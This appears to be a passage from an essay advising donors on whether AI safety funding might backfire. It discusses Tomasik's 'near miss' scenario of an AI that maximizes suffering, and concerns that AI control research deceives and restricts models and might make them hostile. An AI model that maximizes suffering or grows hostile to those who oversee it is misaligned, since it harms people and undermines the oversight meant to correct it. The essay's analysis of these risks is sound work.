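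In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik raises the more unusual worry that an AI system with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with completely alien goals. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create beings that can suffer. An AI that tried to fill the universe with happy minds but had a slightly wrong concept of happiness might create vast numbers of minds with severe depression.

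Tomasik calls such an outcome a near miss. In his most extreme example, an AI has a perfect description of human values but an error reverses the sign, so it creates as much of what people hate as it can. He hopes this is unrealistic, but he gives an everyday parallel from the 2016 US presidential campaign. A member of Hillary Clinton's staff meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which did more harm than gibberish would have because it helped hackers get into her campaign chairman's account.

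Tomasik's argument implies that alignment research could first raise and then lower the risk of a near miss. With no alignment research, nobody comes close enough to the right goals to narrowly miss them, while perfect research would prevent misses altogether. The risk is highest somewhere in between, so the effect of more research depends on whether the field has passed that point.

Donors who mainly want to prevent suffering have the most reason to worry. Suppose the future would otherwise contain one millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Giving an AI a concern for suffering could then remove at most that millionth, but an error that made the AI maximize suffering instead of minimizing it could produce the full amount. On this calculation, which Tomasik himself calls simplistic, the attempt is harmful on average if the chance of such an error is greater than one in a million.

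The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and developers could use repeated checks to make a simple sign error far less likely than that. Tomasik also says it isn't obvious that near misses would cause more suffering overall than other kinds of AI. A paperclip-maker might run painful simulations because they were useful, while an AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst torture. He thinks worried donors would do better to fund work on avoiding near misses than to oppose alignment research.

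AI systems may be able to suffer, now or in the future, and nobody has a reliable way to find out. AI control researchers monitor and restrict models, and deceive them to see how they behave. If models can suffer and companies run millions of copies, these methods could cause harm on a huge scale while protecting people. They might also make a capable system more hostile to the people who restrict it.

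Karnofsky also raises the possibility that some AI systems will have better values than humans. Alignment research could then help humans keep control of systems wiser than they are. He sees this as a reason for humility but still favours the research.

Safety and AI welfare don't always conflict. Interpretability might one day help researchers recognise distress, and Karnofsky is interested in projects such as letting models leave conversations and finding out what they prefer. A donor who takes AI suffering seriously could support that work alongside control research, or ask control researchers how they would change their methods if they found evidence of suffering. This doesn't matter to a donor whose only goal is to prevent a catastrophe for humans, but few people are certain that only human suffering counts.

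### When no probability seems justified

All the calculations so far assume that the donor can put a number on the chance of harm. That is reasonable for ordinary risks such as a die roll, where everyone can agree that the chance of a six is one in six. But in AI safety, a donor may have good arguments that a grant will help and good arguments that it will do harm, with no defensible way to turn them into a probability.

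In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates this problem from a less serious one. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children are conceived that day and therefore much of later history. Helping her might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but refusing to help is just as likely to do so, so these possibilities cancel out in the expected effect. Greaves thinks this simple kind of cluelessness is no reason to worry.

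Complex cluelessness arises when the arguments on the two sides are different in kind. Greaves gives the example of bednets, which save children's lives and may also affect the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and these arguments aren't symmetrical. Research on AI control raises a similar problem. It may help contain a dangerous system long enough for people to fix it, or it may lead a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have abandoned. There is no agreed way to weigh these possibilities, but that doesn't show they are equally likely.

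A donor in this position might use a range of probabilities. In the earlier example of a test that either cuts the risk by two in a billion or raises it by three, the expected reduction was 2 − 5*p*, where *p* is the chance that the test does harm. If the evidence allows any value of *p* from 10% to 60%, the expected effect is between a reduction of 1.5 in a billion and an increase of 1 in a billion. More careful calculation won't narrow this range, because it comes from the arguments themselves.

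Greaves considers three rules for such cases. The most liberal allows the donor to choose either option, since neither is better at every probability in the range. The strictest forbids both, since each is worse than the other at some probability. Under the third, there is no definite answer about which choice is permissible. Greaves finds this rule more promising because it best explains why people find the decision so uncomfortable.

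Greaves doubts how deep the problem goes, however. People choose jobs, have children and vote on taxes with equally tangled arguments on each side, and most still make a judgement and live with it. Other philosophers disagree about the diagnosis. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches an account that doesn't need ranges of probabilities, while *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

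A donor who can't tell whether a grant would make the world better or worse can't tell whether withholding it would, either. Cluelessness is therefore a weak reason not to give, though Greaves notes that some people donate less, or nothing, because they want more confidence that their money will help. It is a stronger reason when the donor has another use for the money whose benefits are clear, such as paying for a medical treatment or supporting their family.

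### What the donor can do

Each of the donor's options depends on a different assumption.

| Option | What it assumes | How it could be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Give to a chosen project | The donor can recognise a harmful project | Other funders know of a danger that the donor doesn't |
| Give to a fund | The managers judge harm better than the donor | One bad assumption affects all the fund's grants |
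| Choose work that few objections touch | A lower chance of harm is worth some loss of expected benefit | The work is harmless because it has little effect |
| Wait | Useful evidence will arrive before the best chances to help have gone | The delay costs more than the evidence is worth |
| Give to another cause | The donor has other goals that money can serve more reliably | The donor gives up a better chance to reduce the risk from AI |

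Giving directly makes most sense for someone who knows the field or the people. A retired regulator, for example, may be better than any fund manager at predicting how officials will respond to a campaign. Other donors can limit the damage from a mistake by starting with a small grant, asking what would make the researchers stop, and paying for the next stage only after seeing the results of the first. These steps help less when the harm is immediate, as when researchers publish a dangerous technique.

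A fund can hear objections that never reach an individual donor. The manager who made the earlier admission thought the Long-Term Future Fund was more careful to avoid speeding up AI than most other funders, but said a donor with good judgement, good contacts and no other priority could probably do better at this. At the time, the fund had not kept good track of which of its past grants had done harm. A donor could ask any fund which grant it most regrets and what it changed afterwards, because a fund that has made hundreds of grants and can't name one it regrets probably hasn't looked for harm.

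Donors who care most about avoiding harm can favour work to which most of the objections don't apply, such as research on how to verify a treaty. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which is about preventing suffering on an enormous scale, recommends narrowly targeted work because broad efforts change many things at once and could backfire. Its examples include designing AI systems less prone to destructive conflict and reducing the risk of near misses.

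The fund manager guessed that someone who wanted to be much more certain of doing good would have to accept less than a thousandth of the expected benefit, and even then might not find a suitable project. If that is right, it is better to avoid the most plausible dangers than to look for a project with no dangers at all.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the donor might learn something. Suppose a grant has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, so its expected effect is +2 units, and a year's delay would reduce both effects by a fifth. If the donor were certain to learn during that year which effect the grant would have, waiting would be worth 60% × 8 = 4.8 units. If they learned nothing and gave anyway, it would be worth 1.6. Waiting is therefore better than giving now if the chance of finding out is above 12.5%.

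Waiting a year is unlikely to settle the question for most research grants. It could for a policy project whose effect depends on an election, or for a new fund that an evaluator is about to examine. A donor who waits should decide in advance what they are waiting for and when they will stop, because otherwise the money may sit in an account indefinitely.

A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping somebody would most naturally give to another cause. Karnofsky recommends global poverty or farm animal welfare to people who want a smaller but more reliable effect. He still thinks AI is probably the most valuable cause to work on, but not by several orders of magnitude, largely because it is so uncertain whether the work helps or harms. He would not give up an exceptional opportunity in another cause for mediocre work on AI.

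He also thinks the case for donating to AI work has been getting stronger, because there are more concrete projects and it is awkward for one or a few large funders to pay for everything. He isn't a neutral judge of AI work's value, because of his ties to Anthropic, but his advice allows a donor to support more than one cause. Someone with $10,000 could give half to bednets and half to an AI safety project, accepting that the second half might do nothing or even some harm.
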